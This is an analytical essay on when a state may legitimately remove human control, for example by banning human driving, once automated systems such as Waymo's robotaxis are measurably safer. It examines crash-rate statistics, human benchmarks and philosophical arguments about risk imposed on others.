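# When it is legitimate to remove human control once AI is measurably safer

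## What it means to remove human control

If a city's automated taxis injure far fewer people per mile than its human drivers do, the city must decide whether people may still drive there. A hospital faces a similar decision when a program reads scans with fewer errors than its radiologists, and so does a benefits office when its software settles claims more accurately than its clerks. These decisions concern human control, which is a person's power to make a decision or to overrule a machine that makes it. A mandate is a binding rule that requires people to use a system or to follow its decisions. The strongest mandate is a ban on human operation, which forbids people to perform the task at all in a given setting.

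In the autumn of 2026, Minneapolis considered requiring human control instead of removing it. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an ordinance that would put a licensed driver in every self-driving car as a "safety monitor", with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Its backers wanted to protect rideshare drivers' jobs and doubted that the cars were safe. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, called the plan a "de facto ban". In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found that Waymo's cars were involved in crashes at a lower rate than human-operated ones. The council passed the rules, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed them, and on October 15 the council fell short of the nine votes it needed to override him (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). The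 vote was 7 to 5 (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*), so most of the members who voted supported requiring a human driver despite the lower crash rate of Waymo's cars.

### The degrees of removal

Several arrangements fall between a car that warns its driver and a city without drivers. The table below lists them from mildest to strictest.

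| Degree | In driving | In medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | A warning light tells the driver that the car is drifting out of its lane | A program marks a suspicious spot on a scan, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis |
| A person must give reasons to overrule it | A delivery driver who leaves the route the system chose must record why | A doctor who prescribes against a drug-interaction alert must type a reason |
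| The machine blocks dangerous acts | A limiter keeps the car below a set speed | An infusion pump refuses any dose above a fixed maximum |
| The machine decides, and a person may override | The car drives itself while a licensed person sits ready to take the wheel | An automated pump sets each insulin dose, and the patient may stop it |
| People may not perform the task | A city forbids human driving on its streets | A regulator forbids doctors to read a certain kind of scan, and the program's reading stands |

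A doctor who must give reasons for her decision keeps full control of it, but giving them takes some effort and leaves a record that an employer or a court can read later. A speed limiter removes control outright, but only over speeds above the limit; the driver still chooses the route, the lane and any lower speed. When the machine decides and a person may override it, the machine's choice becomes the default, so it stands if the person dozes off or is unsure.

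An override is a person's power to stop or replace a machine's decision in a particular case, and that power can be purely formal. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) describe a weapon that picks its own target and leaves the operator very little time to veto the attack, and ask whether a human controls it at all. They also quote an American delegation's warning at arms talks that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike exercises "little, if any, judgment". A radiologist who clicks "agree" on two hundred readings in a shift is in a similar position.

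A mandate can apply to any row of the table. For example, a law can require speed limiters in all new cars and still let people drive them. A machine can also lack an override without human operation being banned. A robotaxi passenger cannot take the wheel, but she chose the ride and may drive her own car tomorrow. Under a ban on human operation, she could not drive her own car either. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, a magazine essay in favor of robotaxis, attributes some of the public resistance to fear of a sudden move from "permitted" to "required", and replies that a government can allow a good thing without requiring anyone to use it.

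### Whose control, whose risk

Rules that remove human control affect three groups: the people who lose control, such as drivers, doctors and officials; the people the decisions are about, such as passengers, patients and benefit applicants; and third parties, who neither make the decisions nor ask for them, such as cyclists in the next lane and pedestrians at a crossing. Third-party risk is the risk an activity places on people who did not choose it.

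On the road, the way people fall into these groups helps the case for a ban. Someone who drives alone is both the person losing control and the person the car carries, and the risk she doesn't bear herself falls on strangers. *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?*, a 2016 legal column in Verdict, observed that many of the expected safety gains from self-driving cars would go to people in other vehicles.

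In a clinic, the doctor loses control, but the patient is the one harmed if a scan is misread. Usually nobody else is in danger, except in cases such as infectious disease. The patient can also consent to a doctor's judgment, whereas the cyclist never consented to anyone's driving. The case against human driving therefore does little to justify a rule against doctors reading scans. That rule would have to be justified by a reason that concerns the patient, who may have her own views about who should have the last word. An applicant for a government benefit is in a weaker position than the patient because she cannot take her claim to a different government.

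### The operator's control and society's control

A driver's power over a single car differs from a society's power over the whole system of cars. Firlej and Taeihagh call the operator's power direct control, which includes remote supervision. Indirect control works through design, testing and the legal conditions that authorities set before a machine goes into use. It can also include the ethical rules a car follows when it can no longer avoid a crash.

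Their reading of American state rules up to 2018 shows how society can keep control of cars when the operator loses it. Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed driver in the seat, ready to take over. California accepted a remote operator who could watch several cars at once. Florida, Michigan and Arizona were among the states that required no driver in the vehicle. States that dropped the driver still had other requirements. Most required a permit, with Arizona the exception. Tennessee and California required equipment that reports a crash automatically and a recorder that stores the car's speed, direction and location in the period before a crash. Cars also had to obey traffic law and bring themselves to a safe condition if something failed. A city that banned human driving could keep all of these rules, and although the person in the car would control nothing, residents could act through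 their council to set speeds, close streets to the cars or withdraw a company's permit.

The vetoed rules in Minneapolis would have kept operator control. That same week, the St. Paul council asked its planning commission to study safeguards on safety, data-sharing and worker protections (MPR News), which is a step toward social control. San Diego's council also called for more safeguards, after months of news about driverless taxis getting in the way of first responders (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, September 2026).

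However, removing the driver does not automatically create social control. Rogelberg noted that Minnesota had no state law on autonomous cars when Minneapolis took up its ordinance. Firlej and Taeihagh found that states required neither independent safety assessors nor any equivalent of the eye test that human drivers take. Social control could also be missing with a licensed person in every front seat, if the city does not know how the software works.

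Some researchers hold that a person must keep control at the moment of decision. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, review the literature on "meaningful human control", an idea that grew out of debates on autonomous weapons. It requires that people can understand a machine's decision, intervene in it and answer for it. Liu and Xu would let machines handle routine work alone, require human supervision at moderate risk, and give people the final decision where the stakes are highest, as with surgical robots. The safety case for removing human control reverses that order. If the machine makes fewer fatal errors than people do, leaving the final decision to a person causes the most deaths in the most dangerous tasks. Which order is right depends largely on whether the people making the final decision catch more errors than they introduce, and the answer may differ between a car and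 an operating theater. It also depends on how much weight to give responsibility, because Liu and Xu value human final decisions partly for showing who is responsible, which error rates don't measure.

### Harm to others and harm to oneself

Whether a state may take control away depends partly on whom it means to protect. In *On Liberty*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce one of its members only "to prevent harm to others", and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". This rule, the harm principle, excludes paternalism, which means limiting a person's choice for that person's own good. According to an analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, lacks that person's consent, and is done only in the belief that it will make that person better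 off.

The word "only" matters there, because a council that bans human driving to protect pedestrians does not act paternalistically, even if the ban also saves drivers' lives. Helmet laws are much closer to pure paternalism. Verdict draws this contrast, granting that libertarians have a comprehensible argument about helmets and seat belts because those devices protect the people who use them.

Medicine is again a hard case, because a rule that stops doctors from overruling a diagnostic program can be paternalistic toward patients even if it isn't toward doctors. The rule restricts the doctor to protect someone else, so for the doctor it looks like a rule against harming others. But for a patient who would rather trust her doctor, it overrides her choice for her own good.

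### Four questions that are easy to run together

A person can believe that using the machine is permitted but not a moral duty, that using it is a duty but a mandate would not do good, or that a mandate would do good but would not be legitimate.

Many Americans do not yet support allowing self-driving cars. In The Argument's poll, 41 percent of respondents wanted their city or town to ban them and 28 percent wanted to allow them. In a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, which Rogelberg cites, 71 percent said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car.

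A moral duty to use the machine would apply whether or not the law required it, much like the duty to keep promises to friends. In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue separately for this duty and for a ban on selling new human-driven cars. They hold that a state could not ban human driving immediately, because most people could not yet afford the substitute.

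The third question is whether a mandate does good overall. It does if it lowers net risk, meaning total expected harm regardless of who suffers it, by enough to outweigh the mandate's drawbacks. A mandate could fail to do good even where most people had a duty to switch, for instance if it stranded people whom the automated service does not reach.

Legitimacy is a body's right to impose a rule, and a rule's benefits do not by themselves give a body that right. The Minneapolis council had seven votes for its monitor rule, which were not enough to impose it over a veto, whether or not the rule was wise. Likewise, a company that ran the safest cars in the world would have no right to forbid anyone else to drive.

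### The simple argument for removal

Verdict called the argument for banning human-driven cars "really quite simple": a ban would save many lives. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, defend a version of it at more length, as do Bhargava and Berkey. Stated so that it could apply to any task, it runs:

1. In a given setting, the machine places less risk of serious harm on other people than human operators do.
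2. The machine is an adequate substitute. It serves the purposes for which people perform the task, about as reliably and at a comparable cost.
3. The state may forbid people to place risks on others that they could easily avoid.
4. Therefore the state may forbid human operation in that setting.

Premise 1 doesn't say how much safer the machine must be. Verdict asked whether a machine ten, a hundred or a thousand times safer would justify a ban, but the argument as it stands would also hold for a much smaller margin. Settling the premise requires a human benchmark, which is the human error or crash rate to compare with the machine's, and that measurement comes next. Premise 1 also depends on shared failures, which are single faults that affect many machines at once because they run the same software. A good average record can hide these faults.

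If premise 2 is false, a ban on driving would stop some people from getting to work. Whether the premise holds depends on a person's income and where they live, so it is tested in the section on who gains and who pays.

The moral argument depends mostly on Premise 3, which is less obvious than it looks. As Verdict pointed out, the law generally requires cars to be "safe enough", and nobody has to drive an especially safe one, such as a Volvo. The section on risk to other people examines whether the premise holds in principle, and the history of earlier safety rules compares it with what states have done. The objections from personal freedom are to the word "easily", because a person who values doing the task herself loses something that no substitute provides.

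Even if the premises are true, line 4 may not follow from them. If a machine with a human override does as well as a machine alone, the state could adopt a milder rule than a ban, so the power to override needs to be examined separately. The premises also don't establish who may impose the ban. The section on the right to decide addresses that question, with medicine and government as the harder cases. The last section considers how much of line 4 can still be defended.

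## How we know whether the machine is safer

The simple argument for removal rests on the factual claim that the machine puts other people at less risk of serious harm than human operators do. In city driving, most of the evidence comes from Waymo's robotaxis, which had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, its robotaxis had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 82 percent fewer that caused any injury. These are its latest figures, announced on September 24, 2026.

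Each percentage compares the robotaxis' crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Someone has to decide what counts as a crash, whose miles to include and which human drivers to use, and some of those decisions change the percentage a lot.

### Counting crashes and miles

Waymo counts a crash as "serious injury or worse" if the police report rates anyone's injury as incapacitating or records a death, whether the person was in the robotaxi, in another car or on foot. The any-injury group also includes crashes after which someone alleged only a minor injury.

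Crash counts for self-driving cars include crashes that other people caused. In June 2026 in Scottsdale, Arizona, for example, a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit a Waymo car waiting at a red light. The SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Counting such crashes is fair because police records for human drivers include them too.

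Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews federal reports on 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and finds that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A ban on human driving would also remove the drivers who make these mistakes. The reduction in crashes that Waymo measures in mixed traffic may therefore understate how much safer streets would be without human drivers, provided that the machines do not share some flaw.

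The counts come from crash reports that companies must file for their self-driving cars under a federal rule, the Standing General Order. Until June 2025 the order covered almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers report much less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which issued the order, estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Counting all reports would make robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are, so Waymo focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

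The comparison also depends on whether the human rate counts crashes or the vehicles in them. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles, so the fair human figure is the number of vehicles in crashes per mile. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles and 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that crashed as often as the average human driver would look about 1.7 times as dangerous if it were compared with the lower figure.

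The mileage figures come from Waymo. Federal rules don't require companies to report miles, and no other operator publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The safety evidence therefore covers only Waymo. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and in 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a former General Motors company, dragged a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. A ban on human driving that let any brand of automated car replace human drivers would need evidence about each brand.

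### Building the human benchmark

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles there. (Its withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 is covered under shared failures.) Waymo then adjusts the benchmark in two ways.

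One adjustment to the human benchmark is for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and robotaxis drive where their customers are. Waymo therefore weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If a fleet drove 80 percent of its miles in a district with four human crashes per million miles and 20 percent in a district with one, its benchmark would be 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 crashes per million miles, regardless of the city's average. After this adjustment, the benchmark for serious-injury crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco.

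The other adjustment is for unreported crashes. If 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, police files contain only 68 of every 100, so the human count has to go up by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo acknowledges that the 32 percent figure, a national estimate, may not fit its cities. It doesn't correct the serious-injury benchmark, so any serious crashes missing from police files would make its cars look worse than they are.

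Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the hour because the available traffic counts are annual averages. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the institute's July finding, reports that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. If this means that robotaxis drive more at night, the comparison is unfair to them. The study also found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Robotaxis may therefore spend more of their time on slow streets, where a collision is less likely to hurt anyone badly, which would bias the comparison in their favor. Nobody has the mileage by hour or speed limit needed to check either possibility.

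### Three crashes where people would have had 58

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8 percent. That works out to about 58 expected crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo's cars. The city figures imply that one of the three was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

With only three crashes, luck could have had a large effect. Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, separate events with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet would have μ crashes on average over a given distance, the chance that it has exactly k is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. A 95 percent interval for the true average runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, because a fleet that averaged 0.6 would have three or more only 2.5 percent of the time, and one that averaged 8.8 would have three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Those limits are about 1 and 15 percent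 of the human number, 58, so the reduction is between roughly 85 and 99 percent if the benchmark is exactly right.

The benchmark is not exactly right, but it would have to be more than six times too high for three crashes to be consistent with an ordinary human record.

Data from a single city can be too sparse to show whether the cars are safer. According to Waymo's June 2026 release, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its cars had driven in Atlanta, and the cars had none. That is a 100 percent reduction, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none 30 percent of the time, since e^(−1.2) is about 0.30. In Los Angeles, where the expected number is now about ten, such a fleet would be very unlikely to have none.

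The count of three serious crashes may also be slightly low. Waymo can't classify a crash as serious without the police report, so it lists the case as "unknown" until the report arrives. Its Phoenix total includes only one serious crash, but the Scottsdale collision and a death in Tempe both happened in that area before the end of June. So at least one of them is missing, perhaps because a report was late or the police judged the injury less severe. A fourth crash would lower the overall reduction from 95 to 93 percent.

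Companies have since reported more injuries of this kind. In July 2026, a driver in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed the center line and hit a Waymo car, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously hurt. In September, an SUV on the wrong side of another Los Angeles street hit a Waymo car head-on (The Machine Record), and in October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit an SUV and then a stopped Waymo (The Machine Record). People in the September and October crashes alleged serious injuries. If police confirm all three cases, no others are found, and Waymo kept driving about 50 million miles a quarter, as it did in spring, the total by the end of October would be six crashes against about 72 expected. That would be a 92 percent reduction, the same as Waymo reported in March 2026, when its cars had driven 170 million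 miles.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, show how far would be enough. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. A fleet with that rate drives n miles without a death with probability (1 − F)^n, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−nF). To show with confidence C that a fleet's death rate is no higher than F, its cars must drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate F would have managed it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−nF) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

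n = −ln(1 − C) / F

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death (−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109) to show with 95 percent confidence even that their death rate is no higher than this. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles.

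Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles and have been in at least two fatal crashes. On January 19, 2025, a car traveling at high speed rear-ended a driverless Waymo stopped at a red light in San Francisco. The six-car pileup killed one person and injured five, according to the technology site SegmentFault. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that on September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe rear-ended an empty Waymo, and a second driver ran over the fallen rider and fled. Waymo told regulators that its car was slowing to let a pedestrian cross a driveway, according to its account reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. There may have been other fatal crashes, because an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) mentions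 a fatal collision that may or may not be the one in San Francisco.

The human figures that Teoh and colleagues collected allow a rough comparison. In and around four of Waymo's cities, drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles off the freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is higher than 1.09 partly because a crash between two cars counts twice. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and Waymo's cars have had at least two. The difference could still be due to chance, because the exact Poisson interval on two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which includes six. If the ratio stayed the same, Waymo would have three fatal crashes against an expected nine at around 410 million miles, which would be just enough to rule out chance. Waymo could reach that distance in early 2027.

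The evidence that the software reduces deaths still depends partly on simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results support the idea that fewer serious injuries will also mean fewer deaths, but Waymo chose and ran the simulations itself.

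Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes while the miles accumulate, as Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list. Waymo regularly changes its software and adds cities, and its totals combine all versions. The company replies that splitting the total by version would leave too few miles for statistical analysis, and that it puts every new release through a separate safety review. A long record is therefore good evidence about past releases, but only indirect evidence about future ones.

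### What outsiders found

Analysts have also objected that most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, according to Quartz's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting. Waymo answers that it uses publicly available crash reports, offers the data for download, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in Waymo's June release that the consistency of the results across cities supports them.

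Teoh and colleagues carried out the most useful outside test. They read the accounts of 977 self-driving incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They discarded incidents that were not real crashes, did not occur on a public road or happened under manual control. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent.

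Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, while human drivers had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40 percent less often, a difference that could still be chance. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that rate is based on only two crashes.

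The 81 percent reduction in injury crashes here and the 82 percent in Waymo's own analysis are closer than we would expect, given how much the underlying crash rates differ. Waymo estimates 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 0.28 and 1.49. The human rates differ even more in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in that difference. The remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes mostly from geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gives most weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. Gaps in California's location data may also have contributed.

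San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. If the city's serious-injury rate were too high by the same factor of 3.6, the benchmark would fall to about 35 crashes. Waymo's three crashes would then be a 91 percent reduction, with an interval from 75 to 98 percent. Waymo would still have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a figure as precise as "95 percent" depends on a benchmark that competent researchers can build quite differently.

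The institute's method has its own weaknesses. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, a skeptical article in the car magazine Jalopnik, Hughes (2026) argued that data on automated cars are much harder to sort than data on human crashes. Teoh and colleagues largely agree. They call their subjective reading of crash reports perhaps their main limitation, and say nobody can keep doing this as fleets grow. However, they counted every "maybe" against the automated cars. Police were also involved in 68 percent of the crashes they judged reportable and 16 percent of those they didn't, so their judgments roughly matched what happened.

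Insurance claims can be counted without relying on police reports. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. Claims are also a better indicator of fault than crash counts, because an insurer normally pays for damage to others when its own client is liable.

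### Harms that crash counts miss

Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by 82 percent, as much as injury crashes did.

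In the institute's data, 15 of the 33 occupied cars were in crashes that caused an injury or had an unclear outcome. If all 64 cars had carried people and the same share had been in such crashes, the rate would still have been about two-thirds below the human rate. Empty cars therefore explain less than half of the advantage.

Other critics object to counting only collisions. According to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), crash counts omit the dangers from robotaxis that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. Hawkins reported in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Drawing on years of safety work at the ride-hailing company Lyft, Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for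 a passenger without the car hitting anything.

Waymo's partial answer to this complaint is that its crash data include cases where one of its cars stops in the road and someone runs into it. But crash statistics leave out patients who die because a car delayed their ambulance, whether a human or a machine was driving. Nobody has counted these delays for both groups, so the size of the problem is unknown. The delays would have to be very common to cancel out the 841 avoided injury crashes, but a city planning to put large numbers of these cars on its streets would have good reason to start counting them.

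Streetsblog also objects that robotaxis add traffic, because they spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Waymo replies that its service would have to raise total traffic by more than 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes. That isn't quite the right calculation, because net risk depends on how many human-driven miles each robotaxi mile replaces. This question belongs with the discussion of who gains and who loses.

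### Which human driver is the right comparison

Waymo's human benchmark includes drunk drivers, people reading their phones, and cars too old to have automatic brakes. The company defends this benchmark as a way to measure the effect of its cars on today's roads. It also points out that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, which is needed to calculate their crash rate. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare robotaxis with either all drivers or only sober, attentive ones, but add that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a robotaxi service "safe".

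The average driver is a reasonable benchmark for deciding whether to permit robotaxis, because a robotaxi ride replaces some ordinary trip. A ban on human driving would be harder to justify on the same figures. It would also stop careful people in new cars, and a machine can be safer than the average driver while being worse than most drivers. A state could instead require automatic braking in every new car, or a device that keeps a drunk person from starting one. The benefit of a ban is only the safety it adds beyond those measures, so the machine should be compared with a sober, alert driver in a modern car.

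There is little direct evidence comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions shrank only slightly, to 86 percent for property damage claims and 90 percent for bodily injury claims. But the people driving those cars could still be drunk or distracted. Waymo tests its software in simulations against a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but there is no crash rate per mile for such drivers.

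A rough calculation can at least set a limit. Kalra and Paddock cite federal figures in which alcohol played a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. We can assume that these groups never overlap, that the same shares apply to serious injuries, and that all these crashes disappear while the miles driven stay the same. We can also assume that automatic braking halves rear-end collisions, which are about a quarter of all crashes, and that no car has it yet. Almost all of these assumptions make the human driver look safer than the evidence warrants.

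| Human benchmark | Serious crashes expected | Reduction, with three observed | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| No drunk, distracted or tired drivers | 27 | 89% | 67–98% |
| The same drivers with automatic braking | 24 | 87% | 63–97% |
| The same, with San Francisco's rate cut by a factor of 3.6 | 14 | 79% | 38–96% |

Even in the last row, Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers. For injuries on surface streets in these five areas, the factual premise of the argument for removing human control looks sound, and it probably holds against careful drivers too. That conclusion doesn't extend to snow, which these cities rarely get, or to freeways. Quartz also cites analysts who note that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Streetsblog would use a stricter standard and compare robotaxis with public transit,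 citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders.

### Systems with no mileage record

Hospitals and government offices are more likely to consider general-purpose AI models, which have no safety record comparable to Waymo's. Nobody logs every decision these models make at work, tracks the resulting harm and compares it with the harm caused by people who did the same job. The evidence is mostly test scores, although studies of diagnosis do compare machines with doctors on the same cases. The section on the power to override discusses those studies.

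An average test score can hide unreliable performance. A model that correctly approves a benefits claim might reject the same claim if a clerk worded the file differently, so a useful test would present each case several times in different words. Human clerks are inconsistent too, so a fair comparison would test them the same way.

To get a comparison as good as Waymo's, a benefits office would have to send a random sample of settled claims to independent reviewers, who would not know whether a clerk or a model had decided each one. The sample would have to include claims that nobody appealed, since an applicant who is wrongly refused may give up. The office would also have to repeat at least part of the review each time the supplier replaced the model.

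## The argument from risk to other people

Waymo's record supports the first premise of the simple argument, at least for injuries on city streets in places with little snow. Whether a state may forbid people to drive there depends on the third premise, that the state may forbid people to impose easily avoidable risks on others. Defenders of this premise compare human drivers to drunk drivers, while their most detailed critic compares them to people who go for a drive on a free afternoon, which the law allows and few people think wrong.

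### The drunk robot

Sparrow and Howard hold that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. They are tempted to say that nobody has the second right, but they concede that ordinary practice contradicts this, since everyone who drives puts others at risk and states allow higher speeds than they would if only safety mattered. In their account, the public resents risk that drivers could avoid without losing the transport and convenience of cars, and they cite the strong support for drunk-driving laws and the growing support for laws against passive smoking.

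Once a machine drives more safely than a person, the extra risk from human driving is avoidable. Sparrow and Howard call a person who then takes the wheel the "moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because she exposes others to more danger than the journey requires. They conclude that selling driverless cars is unethical until the cars are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal after that. They expect lawsuits by injured people to push the law in this direction.

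Taken literally, this argument leaves no period in which both human and machine driving are acceptable. Machines should not be sold while they are even 1 percent more dangerous than people, and should replace human drivers once they are 1 percent safer. Sparrow and Howard expect a less abrupt change in policy. They think the most likely laws would either require new cars to drive themselves with no manual option, or forbid people to drive manually on public roads in cars that can drive themselves.

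Sparrow and Howard also consider which drivers the machine must outperform. A small share of drivers, mostly young or reckless, causes most fatal crashes. A careful driver who switched to a machine that was safer only than the average driver might therefore increase her own risk to reduce the risk to others. Utilitarians, who judge a policy by its total consequences, would accept that trade. Followers of Kant, who object to sacrificing one person for the benefit of others, might wait until the machine was safer than most drivers or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard side with the utilitarians on questions of public health, and expect engineers to close the gap between these standards quickly anyway. For Waymo the gap may already be small, since its cars also appear to compare well with sober, attentive drivers.

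### Choosing the safer means

Sparrow and Howard assert the comparison with drunk driving more than they argue for it. Bhargava and Berkey, whose article appeared in the journal *Social Theory and Practice* in April 2024, try to supply the missing argument. It applies once self-driving cars meet four conditions:

1. Consumers can get them as readily as ordinary cars.
2. They cost about as much as ordinary cars.
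3. They serve the purposes of car travel about as effectively and reliably.
4. They place less risk of death and injury on others.

The argument then needs the moral principle that, when two means to an end are equally available, about equally effective and about equally costly, a person must not use the one that places a significantly higher risk of death and injury on other people. Driving an ordinary car would be the riskier means of getting to work, so a commuter would have to let the machine drive.

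Bhargava and Berkey defend the principle by asking what makes drunk driving wrong. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong, including the few philosophers who think the law punishes it too harshly. It seems to be wrong because it adds risk compared with driving sober. It stays wrong even when the alternative is a nuisance, such as finding a friend to drive or waiting several hours. Explaining this requires a slightly stronger principle, that a person must use the safer means even if it is modestly more burdensome for her. Anyone who accepts the stronger principle must also accept the original one, which applies only when the burdens are about equal. Requiring people to use self-driving cars would also burden them less than drunk-driving laws do, because a passenger can leave when she likes and go where she likes.

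The argument doesn't require human driving to be as dangerous as drunk driving. Bhargava and Berkey would call even a 5 or 10 percent higher risk of death or serious injury significant when it falls on a large population. The measured difference is much greater. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars have 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile, which would mean human drivers have more than five times as many.

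The third condition is harder to meet. Bhargava and Berkey mean cars at level 5 of the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which can drive anywhere a person can, in any conditions, without human attention. Sparrow and Howard would accept level 4 if the car could handle city streets and paved country roads. Waymo's cars, which stay inside areas the company has mapped, meet neither standard. But Bhargava and Berkey apply their principle to one journey at a time. If someone in Phoenix can cross town by robotaxi for about what it costs her to drive, she would already seem to have a duty to take the robotaxi, even though it can't drive everywhere.

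An anonymous reviewer suggested to Bhargava and Berkey that drunk driving is wrong instead because a drunk driver uses a car improperly, whereas a sober driver uses it as its makers intended. Bhargava and Berkey reply that unnecessary danger is no less serious when it comes from proper use. This seems right, since a landlord who runs a leaking gas heater exactly as the manual prescribes still endangers the tenants.

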